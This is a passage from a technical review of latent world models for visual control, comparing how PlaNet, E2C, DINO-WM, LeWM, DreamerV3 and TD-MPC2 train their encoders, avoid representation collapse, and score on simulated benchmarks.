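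A VAE trained with a pixel loss can leave out small objects because the loss sums squared error over all pixels. Suppose leaving out a faint wall pattern causes an error of 0.1 in each of 1,000 pixels, for a total squared error of 10. Leaving out a fireball of 3 by 3 pixels, with an error of 0.5 in each, adds only 2.25. A VAE that can encode only one of them will keep the wall pattern.

Joint training with a decoder does not remove this problem. E2C and PlaNet are also trained to reconstruct every pixel, which likewise encourages them to encode the wall. Their other losses encourage keeping information that helps prediction, but in PlaNet the image term usually far outweighs the reward term. Hafner and colleagues suggested learning without reconstruction to handle tasks with more visual variety.

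As a different remedy, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed training the VAE together with a recurrent network that predicts rewards. The VAE might then mainly encode the parts of the image that matter for the task, but it may no longer suit a new task without retraining. A VAE trained on images alone can serve any task in the same environment, as long as its codes contain the information that task requires.

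### Collecting data once or throughout training

"Two-stage" can also describe how the data are collected. PlaNet starts with five episodes of random actions. After every 100 training updates, it plays one more episode, choosing actions with the partly trained model and adding a little random noise, and adds that episode to the training set. Data collected by planning with the model were necessary on the cart-pole, finger and walker tasks.

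This is probably because random actions rarely reach the states that matter in those tasks. Random pushes seldom swing a pole up, and a two-legged robot that moves at random mostly lies on the floor, so a model trained on such data has no basis for predicting walking. Random actions provide more useful data in Take Cover and Car Racing, where a random player meets fireballs and a random driver sees plenty of road. Ha and Schmidhuber wrote that one round of data collection was enough for their simple tasks. For harder ones, they suggested rewarding the agent for reaching situations that the model predicts badly, so that it would collect the data the model lacks.

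Separate training is also awkward when the agent keeps collecting data. Training the encoder on new kinds of images changes the codes of the old ones, so the dynamics model has to learn again from the new codes. Keeping the encoder fixed, as SOLAR effectively does, avoids this, but then the early random data determine what the encoder can represent. With joint training, the encoder and the dynamics model adapt to each new episode together.

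### Predicting images or only rewards

If images contain so much irrelevant detail, a model might do better to predict only rewards. Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* on seven simulated control tasks, using CEM for planning in every agent. They compared a model that predicted only rewards with four that also predicted images. The four differed in whether they predicted transitions between latent states or between images, and in whether they predicted the reward from the latent state or from the predicted image. PlaNet uses the latent space for both.

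In one experiment, each agent collected its own data. In another, every model trained on the same 1.25 million samples, pooled from the recordings of all the agents, so that differences in exploration could not affect the result. The table gives the average over the seven tasks in the second experiment. Each task's score is the 90th percentile of 100 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, and the highest possible score is 1,000.

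| Transition | Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No image prediction | Reward model only | 477 |
| Image to image | Predicted image | 682 |
| Image to image | Latent state | 677 |
| Latent | Latent state | 625 |
| Latent | Predicted image | 506 |

The reward-only model had the lowest average. It got nearly full scores on two tasks, reaching a target and catching a ball in a cup, but only 217 on the running cheetah, where the model with PlaNet's design scored 502. Predicting images did not guarantee success, though, since the design in the last row predicted them and did only slightly better than the reward-only model.

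Babaeizadeh and colleagues also had the PlaNet-like model predict only the centre of the image, or a shrunken version of it, while still giving the model the whole image as input. The fewer pixels it had to predict, the worse it performed. When they made the models smaller, the score on the cheetah task fell. It correlated strongly with the error in the predicted images (−0.92 for the PlaNet-like model) but hardly at all with the error in the predicted rewards (0.17). Image error and score showed no such link on the finger and cup tasks, partly because the scores hardly varied.

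The best model on shared data was often not the best when each agent explored for itself. On the walker, the design that predicted from image to image and read the reward from the latent state scored highest on the shared data, at 731, but did poorly when it collected its own. Babaeizadeh and colleagues speculate that some error in a model can help, because an overoptimistic prediction sends the agent to places it would otherwise avoid. An agent that keeps collecting data can then learn from the places where the prediction was wrong. The first Take Cover controllers failed by exploiting similar model errors because they were trained once in a fixed model, with no new data to correct it.

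Babaeizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that these results cover only agents that plan, a fixed amount of training data and scenes with plain backgrounds. The results show that a reward gives the encoder too little to learn from, because it provides one number per step, while a small colour image provides 12,288. They leave open whether the missing signal has to come from pixels. Later models such as TD-MPC2 and LeWM take it from the next latent state instead, so they have to deal with collapse.

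### Collapse and its remedies

Consider a model with no decoder that trains only to predict the next latent state:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}} = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2$$

If the encoder shrinks all its codes to a tenth of their size, the squared prediction error falls a hundredfold, but the predictions are no more useful. Shrinking the codes to zero removes the error. Every image and the goal then have the same code, so a planner gives all action sequences the same score.

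Like a decoder or PC3's contrastive decoys, predicting rewards and values can keep the encoder from ignoring its input, since an encoder that did so could not support such predictions. TD-MPC2 relies on this method, which works only if there are rewards. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained TD-MPC2 on recordings without rewards and used it to plan towards goal images. It failed all 50 problems in each of four tasks. They attribute the failures to the missing reward signal, without which the model struggles to learn good latent states.

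Methods that predict neither pixels nor rewards often keep a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a moving average of the first copy's past weights. The second copy provides the prediction targets, which therefore change only slowly. No gradient flows into this copy, so training cannot directly move the prediction and its target toward each other. This works well in practice, but *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) points out that the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined objective, which makes it hard to say when it will fail.

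PLDM, an earlier model that also trains end to end, adds explicit penalties. One applies when the standard deviation of any entry of the latent state across a batch falls below 1, and rises to about 0.9 when the standard deviation is 0.1. Alone, it would allow every entry to hold the same number, so another penalty discourages correlations between entries. Further terms keep successive states close together, require states to vary over time, and train the model to recover the action from two successive states. The complete loss has seven terms with six adjustable weights.

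Trying every combination of ten values for six loss weights would take a million training runs. Maes and colleagues tried 256 combinations on PushT and used the best one for all tasks, with two of its six weights set to zero. Several of the loss terms still fluctuated during training instead of falling steadily.

### One penalty instead of six

LeWM replaces these penalties with a single one, SIGReg, which pushes the codes in each batch towards a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one in every direction:

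$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

Here $Z$ is the set of codes in the batch and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Testing whether points in 192 dimensions follow a Gaussian is difficult, so SIGReg draws 1,024 random directions and projects the codes onto each. A theorem by Cramér and Wold states that a distribution is fixed by its projections onto all directions, so if every projection is Gaussian, the whole distribution is too. For each direction, SIGReg then computes

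$$\int w(t)\,\Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{i t h_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 dt$$

where $h_1, \dots, h_N$ are the projected codes and $w$ is a weighting function. The average inside the bars is a fingerprint of the distribution of the projected codes, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the fingerprint of a standard Gaussian. If all codes collapse to zero, the average is 1 for every $t$. The squared difference from the Gaussian value is then 0.15 at $t = 1$ and 0.75 at $t = 2$, so the penalty is large. It also detects a partial collapse. If all the codes lie on one line, the projections onto directions at right angles to the line are all zero.

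The prediction error changes the encoder through both the starting state and the target, as E2C's latent KL term does, while SIGReg keeps the codes spread out, so training needs no copy of the encoder and no blocked gradient. Maes and colleagues found that the number of random directions made almost no difference, which leaves $\lambda$ as the only setting to tune. They recommend tuning it by bisection, which would need about four runs to choose among ten values if performance rises to a single peak and then falls.

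A spread-out latent space can still encode the wrong information. If the background differs between recordings but never changes within one, an encoder that stored only the background would make the next latent state perfectly predictable, and its codes could still vary enough across a batch to satisfy the penalty. Early in LeWM's training, images decoded from its latent states showed mainly such slowly changing features, and the agent and objects appeared later. The decoder was trained separately and had no effect on the encoder, so the latent state's 192 numbers evidently came to hold most of the scene without any reconstruction loss.

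### DINO-WM: an encoder that never trains on the task

Another way to rule out collapse is to use a pretrained encoder and keep its weights fixed. DINO-WM does this with DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on about 142 million varied photographs, and trains only the transition model, which learns to predict the encoding of the next frame. As in World Models, the encoder and the transition model are trained separately, but the encoder's training data come from outside the environment.

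DINOv2 divides an image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The latent state therefore has 75,264 numbers, about two thirds as many as the original image of 196 by 196 pixels in three colours. It organises the image's content better than the pixels do but compresses it little, whereas E2C's latent state has only two or three numbers.

Zhou and colleagues trained DINO-WM and several other models on the same recordings, without rewards, and gave each model a goal image to reach. The test had 50 problems for each task in the table. In Maze the agent pushes a ball through a maze, and in Reach a two-joint arm must match a whole pose. Here DreamerV3 trains its encoder and RSSM jointly with a decoder, and a planner replaces its policy. The next three rows use DINO-WM's transition model with other fixed encoders, each of which summarises the whole image in one vector.

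| Model | Maze | Wall | Reach | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, trained on the task | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% |
| R3M, fixed, one vector | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, fixed, one vector | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% |
| DINOv2, fixed, one vector | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| DINO-WM: DINOv2, fixed, all patches | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |

DINO-WM did far better on the two tasks that need precise control. Pretraining alone does not explain this, because the same DINOv2 encoder succeeded in only 44% of PushT problems when it reduced each image to a single summary vector. A summary made for recognising objects in photographs probably records that a block is present but not its exact position and orientation. R3M, which learned from videos of people handling objects, had the same difficulty.

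Even with a pretrained encoder, the transition model needs data from the environment. DINO-WM succeeded on PushT 8% of the time when trained on 200 recorded episodes, 48% with 1,000, 72% with 5,000, and 92% with all 18,500. The encoder can already represent a block, but the transition model can only learn from recordings how the block moves when the agent pushes it off-centre.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a version whose transition model was trained to reconstruct images through a decoder. Its success rate on PushT was 80%, compared with 92% without the decoder loss. On 50 problems that would be a difference of six, which could be chance, but the result is not evidence that reconstructing pixels helps once the features are good.

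DINO-WM is slow because its latent state is large. One CEM search with 1,000 action sequences took 53 seconds on a workstation GPU. That is acceptable for simulated deformable objects, where the simulator takes about three seconds per step, but not for a robot that has to react quickly.

### LeWorldModel: training everything from pixels

LeWM returns to a short latent state. Its encoder, a vision transformer with about 5 million parameters, reduces a frame of 224 by 224 pixels to 192 numbers, about 390 times fewer than DINO-WM uses. The transition model has about 10 million parameters and trains jointly with the encoder for a few hours on one GPU. Maes and colleagues used 10,000 to 20,000 recorded episodes per task, without rewards. In each test, the goal was a state the recorded agent had reached 25 steps after the starting state.

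LeWM did better than DINO-WM and PLDM on PushT and Reacher. On PushT its success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's, and it beat DINO-WM even when DINO-WM also received readings of the agent's position. DINO-WM was slightly ahead on Cube, and LeWM came last of the three on TwoRoom, the simplest task. In later tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, the standard LeWM succeeded 85% to 95% of the time on PushT and 71% to 91% of the time on the other three tasks.

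LeWM planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM and finished a complete search in under a second. When Maes and colleagues gave both models the same amount of computation instead of the same number of action sequences, LeWM was well ahead on PushT and also on Cube. DINO-WM's small advantage on Cube therefore depends on it having more computing time than LeWM.

LeWM's encoder learned precise manipulation from the task's own recordings, with a latent state much smaller than DINO-WM's. So joint training as such doesn't explain DreamerV3's weak 30% on PushT. Possible causes include DreamerV3's reconstruction loss and its design for learning from rewards.

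The SIGReg penalty probably explains the poor result on TwoRoom. Only the position of a dot varies in this task, so the images have two degrees of freedom, but SIGReg penalizes codes that don't look Gaussian in 192 dimensions. To reduce the penalty, the encoder has to bend and fold a flat map of the rooms. A linear readout still recovered the dot's position with a correlation of 0.996, as good as PLDM's, so the codes contained the position but distorted the distances. This fits the finding by You, Tao and colleagues that straight-line distance in LeWM's latent space misleads the planner on this task.

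LeWM also lost some detail that the pretrained encoder kept. On Cube, Maes and colleagues trained a small network to predict the rotation of the robot's gripper from the latent state. The correlation between predicted and true rotation was 0.92 with DINO-WM's features and 0.21 with LeWM's. LeWM was as good as DINO-WM at locating the gripper, and the images decoded from its predictions showed the scene correctly except for the gripper's angle.

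A related test suggests that LeWM also drops some kinds of detail that a planner can do without. Maes and colleagues altered recordings and measured how much the prediction error rose. The error rose sharply in all three environments when an object jumped to a random place, but the rise was smaller and not statistically significant when an object changed colour. A VAE trained on pixels would have had to encode the colour. However, which details count as irrelevant depends on the training data, and a task that required sorting objects by colour would need this one.

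### When each regime wins

The case for joint training is strongest when a planner has to search a small latent space using distances to a goal image, and only a limited number of recordings from a single environment are available. The E2C baselines failed completely in this setting, and LeWM's results on PushT show that joint training still works well in it at a larger scale. Joint training also suits an agent that keeps collecting data, because the encoder can adapt to the new situations the agent encounters.

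Training an autoencoder first on the task's own images is adequate when the controller learns from reward and needs only some useful features. World Models succeeded this way, and later Car Racing experiments even replaced the trained networks with random ones. Training the encoder first is also convenient for very large models. Dreamer 4 trains its image encoder and then freezes it, so a large transformer can learn long sequences from compact codes. Its latent states don't have to measure distance to a goal because the agent learns from recorded actions and rewards.

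A pretrained encoder is the safer choice when the scenes are visually complex, the recordings are too uniform to train an encoder, or nobody knows yet which details a future task will need. DINO-WM's advantage on Cube and its better encoding of the gripper's rotation are examples. A pretrained encoder helps less with new physics. When Zhou and colleagues moved the walls and doors to new positions, DINO-WM succeeded 82% of the time, only slightly more often than DreamerV3 (76%). When the agent had to push two new shapes, DINO-WM succeeded 34% of the time and DreamerV3 18%.

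One can also combine the two approaches by keeping the pretrained encoder fixed and training a small compressor on its patch features together with the transition model. This could make planning nearly as fast as in LeWM and still use features that already separate objects from their background. But the prediction loss also trains the compressor, so it can collapse just as a full encoder can, and it needs one of the same remedies. The compressor would also have to preserve the position information that DINOv2's summary vector loses.

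It is uncertain how much of the difference between these systems comes from the training regime alone. DINO-WM and LeWM differ in latent state size and encoder training data, as well as in whether prediction errors are used to train the encoder. Watter and colleagues' baselines come closest to changing only that last factor, but they used small black-and-white images and only a few thousand transitions. The same test with a modern encoder would compare LeWM with a copy whose encoder is trained with SIGReg and a reconstruction loss, without gradients from the transition model.

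## The tasks each method solved and what they tested

Almost all the evidence for these systems comes from simulated tasks, and each task tests only some of the difficulties a method could face. A method that controls a pendulum from images may still fail when a foot hits the ground or an object rolls out of view.

### What each task adds

The plane is the simplest of E2C's tasks. Its state is the agent's two coordinates, both visible in one image, and nothing moves unless the agent does. The pendulum's state includes a velocity, which can't be seen in a single frame. The same is true of the cart-pole and the three-link arm, whose states have four and six numbers instead of the pendulum's two.

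PlaNet's tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots with standard rewards. Three involve contacts, which change velocities abruptly: a cheetah-like robot runs, a jointed finger spins an object, and a walker has to get up off the floor before it can walk. Two others have sparse rewards. The reacher, a jointed arm, gets a reward only while its hand overlaps the goal area, and the cup task gives none until the ball is in the cup. In the cart-pole swing-up, the agent has to plan far ahead and remember where the cart is when it leaves the picture.

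| Method | Task | Images | Data for the model | Goal | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2C | Plane with obstacles | One, 40 × 40 | 3,000 sampled transitions | Goal image | Separately trained autoencoders, true dynamics |
| E2C | Pendulum swing-up | Two, 48 × 48 | 15,000 sampled transitions | Goal image | Same |
| E2C | Cart-pole balancing | Two, 80 × 80 | 15,000 sampled transitions | Goal image | Same |
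| E2C | Three-link arm | Two, 128 × 128 | 30,000 sampled transitions | Goal image | Same |
| World Models | Car Racing | One, 64 × 64, colour | 10,000 random episodes | Game score | DQN, A3C, leaderboard |
| World Models | Take Cover (VizDoom) | One, 64 × 64, colour | 10,000 random episodes | Survival time | Random player, leaderboard |
| PlaNet | Six control-suite tasks | One, 64 × 64, colour | 1,000 episodes, nearly all from planning | Reward | A3C, D4PG, true simulator |

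RCE's experiments reused the four E2C tasks and added noise, with E2C as the baseline.

### E2C's cart-pole and three-link arm

In E2C's cart-pole task, the pole starts upright and almost still, and the controller succeeds if the pole never leans by more than 0.85 radians, about 49 degrees. In the arm task, a three-joint arm starts in a random position and has to straighten all its joints and stay there. E2C uses an eight-dimensional latent state for both tasks.

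Watter and colleagues compared one example run of E2C per task with a run from the same starting state by a planner that used the true dynamics. E2C's trajectory cost was 11.13 on the cart-pole, against 7.28 for the planner, and 85.12 on the arm, against 60.74. They describe E2C's costs as only slightly worse, but the costs are 53% and 40% higher. The averages over 30 starting states in the paper's appendix are better evidence than these single runs.

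| Model | Cart-pole: cost | Cart-pole: success | Arm: cost | Arm: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 15.3 | 100% | 59.5 | 100% |
| E2C | 22.2 | 93% | 90.2 | 90% |
| Non-linear E2C | 32.0 | 63% | 460.4 | 40% |
| E2C, no latent KL term | 48.9 | 0% | 1,246.7 | 0% |
| VAE with slowness, separate | 49.1 | 0% | 1,275.5 | 0% |

On the arm, E2C succeeded from 27 starts and its non-linear variant from 12. Chance in the choice of starts would almost never produce a gap that large. This result supports locally linear transitions more strongly than the pendulum result, where the counts were 27 and 19, but it is little evidence of how often training produces a good model. When Levine and colleagues later trained ten E2C models per task, the average model kept the cart-pole at its goal for only 7.3% of the time steps.

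For these two tasks, Watter and colleagues planned with AICO, which, unlike iLQR, accounts for uncertainty in the latent state. Over ten starting states, AICO and iLQR had nearly the same cost on the arm (93.0 and 93.8) and similar costs on the cart-pole (12.6 and 14.6). Using E2C's uncertainty estimates therefore neither harmed the plans nor clearly improved them.

The trained cart-pole models consistently and wrongly predicted that the pole would drift slightly to the right when no force acted on the cart. Watter and colleagues attribute this to the coarse images. If the drawn pole is 30 pixels long, its tip moves by one pixel for every two degrees of tilt, so two successive frames of a slowly falling pole can look identical. Stacking frames reveals the pole's velocity only if the pole moves enough between frames to change a pixel.

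The PlaNet paper describes the earlier successes of E2C and RCE as balancing cart-poles and controlling two-link arms, but the arm had three links in both cases. Its broader point that the earlier tasks were simple still holds, because none of the four E2C tasks involves contacts, sparse rewards or objects that leave the view.

### PlaNet's scores on the control suite

A control-suite episode lasts 1,000 simulator steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, so the highest possible score is 1,000. Hafner and colleagues compared PlaNet with published results for two model-free methods. D4PG, among the strongest at the time, learned from images, while A3C received the robot's true positions and velocities. Both trained for 100,000 episodes per task, and PlaNet trained for 1,000. PlaNet's scores are averages over five training runs with ten test episodes each.

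| Task | A3C, true states | D4PG, images | PlaNet, images | CEM with the true simulator | PlaNet's action repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 558 | 862 | 821 | 850 | 8 |
| Reacher | 285 | 967 | 832 | 964 | 4 |
| Cheetah run | 214 | 524 | 662 | 656 | 4 |
| Finger spin | 129 | 985 | 700 | 825 | 2 |
| Cup catch | 105 | 980 | 930 | 993 | 4 |
| Walker walk | 311 | 968 | 951 | 994 | 2 |

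PlaNet passed A3C's final score on every task within 100 episodes, although A3C had the easier input. It beat D4PG only on the cheetah, by 26%. It scored slightly lower than D4PG on the cart-pole, cup and walker, and much lower on the reacher (832 against 967) and the finger (700 against 985). Across the six tasks, PlaNet averaged 816 and D4PG averaged 881.

Hafner and colleagues reported that PlaNet needed about 200 times less experience than D4PG. They estimated from published learning curves how many episodes D4PG needed to reach PlaNet's final score. The resulting factors ranged from 40 on the reacher to over 500 on the cheetah, where D4PG never reached that score. The episode totals give a factor of only 100. A larger factor requires PlaNet to have reached its final score before training ended, but the paper does not list the episode counts behind the factors. A factor of 200 would fit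 the results after 500 episodes, when PlaNet was already close to D4PG on every task except the finger.

The true-simulator column estimates an upper bound on PlaNet's performance, because it shows what the same planner achieves with perfect predictions. The bound applies only to this planner with these settings, and PlaNet slightly exceeded it on the cheetah, as D4PG did on three tasks. Babaeizadeh and colleagues also found that planning with learned models occasionally outscored planning with the true simulator, for example when balancing a cart-pole.

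The column still helps show where PlaNet loses points. On the reacher, the planner with perfect predictions nearly matched D4PG, so almost all of PlaNet's 135-point shortfall comes from its model. On the finger, perfect predictions would recover 125 of the 285 missing points. The other 160 are lost because of the planner, which has a short horizon and no estimate of later rewards.

### Action repeat as a hidden setting

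Action repeat was the only setting PlaNet changed between tasks. On the cart-pole, where the agent must swing the pole up in stages, a repeat of 8 lets PlaNet plan 96 steps ahead. On the finger and walker tasks, a repeat of 2 gives a horizon of only 24 steps but much finer control. Hafner and colleagues list action repeat among the settings that mattered most.

Results from Babaeizadeh and colleagues suggest how much the choice of action repeat matters. They used a repeat of four for every task and trained a model with PlaNet's design on pooled recordings. On the reacher, cheetah and cup, where PlaNet also used a repeat of four, the model scored 994, 502 and 996, against PlaNet's 832, 662 and 930. On the three tasks where PlaNet used a different repeat, the model scored roughly half as much as PlaNet: 413 against 821 on the cart-pole, 373 against 700 on the finger and 552 against 951 on the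 walker. The experiments differ in other ways, including the training data, so action repeat may not explain the whole drop. Still, the pattern suggests that PlaNet's results across the six tasks depended partly on adjusting the repeat by task.

### One agent for all six tasks

Hafner and colleagues also trained a single PlaNet agent on all six tasks at once. The robots have different numbers of motors, so they padded the shorter action vectors with unused entries. In each round of data collection, the agent played one episode of every task. It received no task label and had to infer the task from the images. The agent learned all six tasks but needed more episodes of each than an agent trained on that task alone.

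This shows that one transition model can represent the dynamics of several robots. It only mildly tests whether the model can tell tasks apart, because each robot appears in only one task and looks very different from the others. A harder test would give the same walker two tasks, such as standing and running, so that the model could not tell from the first image which reward applies.

Hansen and colleagues took the idea much further with TD-MPC2, although their agents received readings of the robot's state instead of images. They trained on 545 million recorded transitions from 80 tasks, which 240 single-task agents had produced, and gave the model a learned vector for each task. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score rose with the size of the model:

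| Parameters | Score | GPU days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 million | 49.5 | 4.2 |
| 19 million | 57.1 | 5.3 |
| 48 million | 68.0 | 12 |
| 317 million | 70.6 | 33 |

A 19-million-parameter model pretrained on 70 tasks then practised each of ten new tasks for 20,000 steps. It scored about twice as high as a model trained from scratch.

### Goals, data and backgrounds

E2C's success rates and PlaNet's scores measure different things, and the PlaNet paper does not test E2C or RCE on the control suite. E2C defines a task with a goal image, which could not describe running or spinning. PlaNet uses rewards, which can describe such tasks, but only a simulator provides them without extra work.

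The amounts of data are also hard to compare. E2C learned the pendulum from 15,000 transitions, while PlaNet, with an action repeat of four, makes 250,000 decisions in 1,000 episodes, about 17 times as many. But only a simulator can supply E2C's randomly sampled starting states, such as an upright pendulum at any speed, whereas PlaNet has to discover how to reach such states.

All ten tasks also have plain scenes and fixed rendering, which makes learning by reconstruction easier. The decoder can store an unchanging background in its weights, so the latent state needs to encode only what moves, and almost everything that moves in these tasks matters for control. PlaNet's good results with a decoder are therefore little evidence of how well it would work on a robot in a busy room.

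### The same tasks in 2025 and 2026

Several of PlaNet's tasks are now close to solved with the same amount of experience. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested DreamerV3 on 20 control-suite tasks from images, with a budget of one million simulator steps, equivalent to PlaNet's 1,000 episodes. The table uses the task scores from the DreamerV3 preprint. DrQ-v2 is a 2021 method that learns a policy without a model and trains on randomly altered copies of its images (data augmentation).

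| Task | PlaNet | DrQ-v2 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 821 | 863 | 861 |
| Reacher | 832 | 944 | 951 |
| Cheetah run | 662 | 716 | 836 |
| Finger spin | 700 | 862 | 589 |
| Cup catch | 930 | 928 | 972 |
| Walker walk | 951 | 768 | 961 |
| Average | 816 | 847 | 862 |

DreamerV3 scored higher than PlaNet on every task except the finger, where it scored more than 100 points lower. When it received the finger's positions and velocities instead of images, it scored 931 in half as many steps. The agent can control the finger well, so the difficulty seems to lie in what the model extracts from the images.

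The PlaNet paper's most striking claim, in 2018, was that planning with a learned model needed about a hundredth of the experience of the best model-free method. Three years later, the model-free DrQ-v2 matched PlaNet's average from the same million steps. That weakens the claim, because the hundredfold saving partly reflected how inefficient model-free methods were in 2018, as well as how useful the model was. DreamerV3's lead over DrQ-v2 is clearer across all 20 tasks, where they average 786 and 705. (The preprint's table appears to swap its labels for the mean and the median.) Some of those tasks remain hard for DreamerV3, which scored 229 on swinging up the two-link acrobot and 227 on making a one-legged robot hop.

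TD-MPC2's ranking on image-based tasks depends on who runs the comparison. Hansen and colleagues found it level with DreamerV3 and DrQ-v2 on ten tasks. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues ran its official code on all 20 and found DreamerV3 ahead. They add that the code stacks frames and augments images, which they consider crucial to its performance but which the TD-MPC2 paper does not document. They also report that training from images took eight days. *VIGOR* (2026) found TD-MPC2 ahead of the Dreamer agents and builds on it for that reason. The models also differ in size. Hansen and colleagues compared a TD-MPC2 agent of 5 million parameters with a DreamerV3 agent of about 20 million, while DreamerV3's default size in the 2025 paper is 200 million. Because the rankings vary this much, the image-based suite no longer separates the best agents reliably.

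The methods differ more clearly on tasks with many joints, where the inputs are usually state readings. On 104 such tasks, Hansen and colleagues found that TD-MPC2 outperformed DreamerV3 in every group. DreamerV3 sometimes became numerically unstable when controlling a simulated dog and had trouble picking up and stacking objects.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) measures how much planning contributes to TD-MPC2's performance. On its main set of control-suite tasks, the full agent's average score was 657, compared with 367 when it acted with its policy network alone. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, the success rate fell from 67% to 38% without planning. This is some of the clearest evidence that search in the latent space improves performance, because the model and its training stay the same. The result may not apply to policies that have to act by themselves, such as DreamerV3's, because TD-MPC2's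 policy mainly has to suggest good candidates to the search.

*DyMoDreamer* (2025) keeps the recurrent state-space model and reports better scores than DreamerV3 on control-suite tasks whose important objects are few and independent. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 and LeWM to represent three families of models. Their latent states have 512, 1,536 and 192 numbers, far more than E2C's two to eight, so today's encoders are under much less pressure to find the few quantities that describe the robot.

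Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks, many of them outside the suite, with one set of settings. DreamerV3 repeats actions only where that is a benchmark's convention. The hardest task was obtaining a diamond in Minecraft, where rewards are sparse and most of the world is out of view. An episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, and the agent gets one point for each of 12 items on the way to the diamond. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points after 100 million steps, about 100 days of game time, while the best of three other methods averaged 7.1. The agent found at least one diamond in every training run, but in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. The researchers had also made blocks break faster, because an untrained agent would almost never hold the mouse button long enough to break one.

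### Small objects and moving backgrounds

In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) tested tasks where the important part of the image is tiny. They shrank the objects in five control-suite tasks. For example, they reduced the ball in the cup task to a twelfth of its size, the cart-pole's pole to a twentieth of its width, and the reacher's target to a third of its size. If the ball's diameter shrinks twelvefold, its area and its share of a pixel loss shrink 144-fold.

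Their agent is DreamerV3 without the decoder. In its place, a loss compares the latent state with the encoder's features for the current image. A linear layer maps the latent state to a vector of the same length as the features, and the program computes the correlation $C_{ij}$ between entry $i$ of one vector and entry $j$ of the other across a batch. The loss is

$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

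The left-hand sum rewards a latent state from which each feature can be predicted, and the right-hand sum discourages entries that repeat each other. If each of two entries matches its own feature and nothing else, the loss is 0. If both entries hold the same quantity, all four correlations are 1 and the loss is $2\alpha$.

Morihira and colleagues found that this agent performed about as well as DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on 20 standard tasks and much better than both on the five tasks with shrunken objects. Training took 4.4 hours per million steps, compared with 7.0 for their own version of DreamerV3. Random image shifts, which several agents without a decoder need to avoid collapse, barely helped on the standard tasks and clearly hurt performance on those with shrunken objects. A shift of a few pixels matters little for a large robot, but it can move a tiny target by more than its own width.

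In the same study, DreamerV3 performed poorly when its decoder was removed and not replaced. Hafner and colleagues found on 14 tasks that DreamerV3 depends more on its reconstruction loss than on its reward and value predictions. Together with the reward-only models of Babaeizadeh and colleagues, these results suggest that an agent has to learn about the image but can do so without reproducing every pixel.

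Moving backgrounds test a model with a large distraction instead of a small target. *MuDreamer* (2024), which also drops the decoder, replaces the background of control-suite tasks with real-world videos. A decoder can't store a changing video in its weights, so the latent state has to encode it. The video is useless for control, but it covers more pixels than a small ball, so the pixel loss favours it, just as the loss favoured Doom's walls over a fireball.

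Removing the decoder does not make an agent immune to visual distractions. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) contrasts DreamerV3, whose reconstruction loss encourages it to keep irrelevant detail from corrupted images, with TD-MPC2, which has no such loss but still computes its latent state from the corrupted pixels. An encoder trained on clean scenes can map an unfamiliar background to a latent state that the transition model and value function were not trained on. Training with distractions would not necessarily help with new ones, so *VIGOR* aims for agents that cope with changed visuals without retraining.

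*HarmonyDream* (2023) takes another approach, automatically adjusting the weights of the image and reward losses during training so that the loss over thousands of pixels does not outweigh the loss on a single reward. Adding this to DreamerV3 improved results on robot-arm tasks and in Minecraft.

Morihira and colleagues expect their loss to resist moving backgrounds as well, because it doesn't reward reproducing pixels, but they leave testing this to future work. Their expectation may be wrong, because the loss makes the latent state match the encoder's features, and if those features include the moving background, the latent state has to include it too.

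### Physical robots

E2C, RCE, World Models and PlaNet were tested only in simulation. SOLAR was the exception among the early latent methods, as it stacked blocks and pushed a mug with a real robot arm. The control-suite scores of the Dreamer agents and TD-MPC2 also come from simulators, where a fall does no damage and an episode can restart at once.

*DreamerNav*, which applies world models to indoor navigation among moving obstacles, cites real-world deployments as evidence that such models generalise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control but lists robustness, reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems. Hansen and colleagues warn that giving a learned model unrestricted control of a physical robot without additional safety checks can lead to catastrophic failure. High benchmark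 scores do not remove that risk, because an average over test episodes can hide a rare but damaging mistake.
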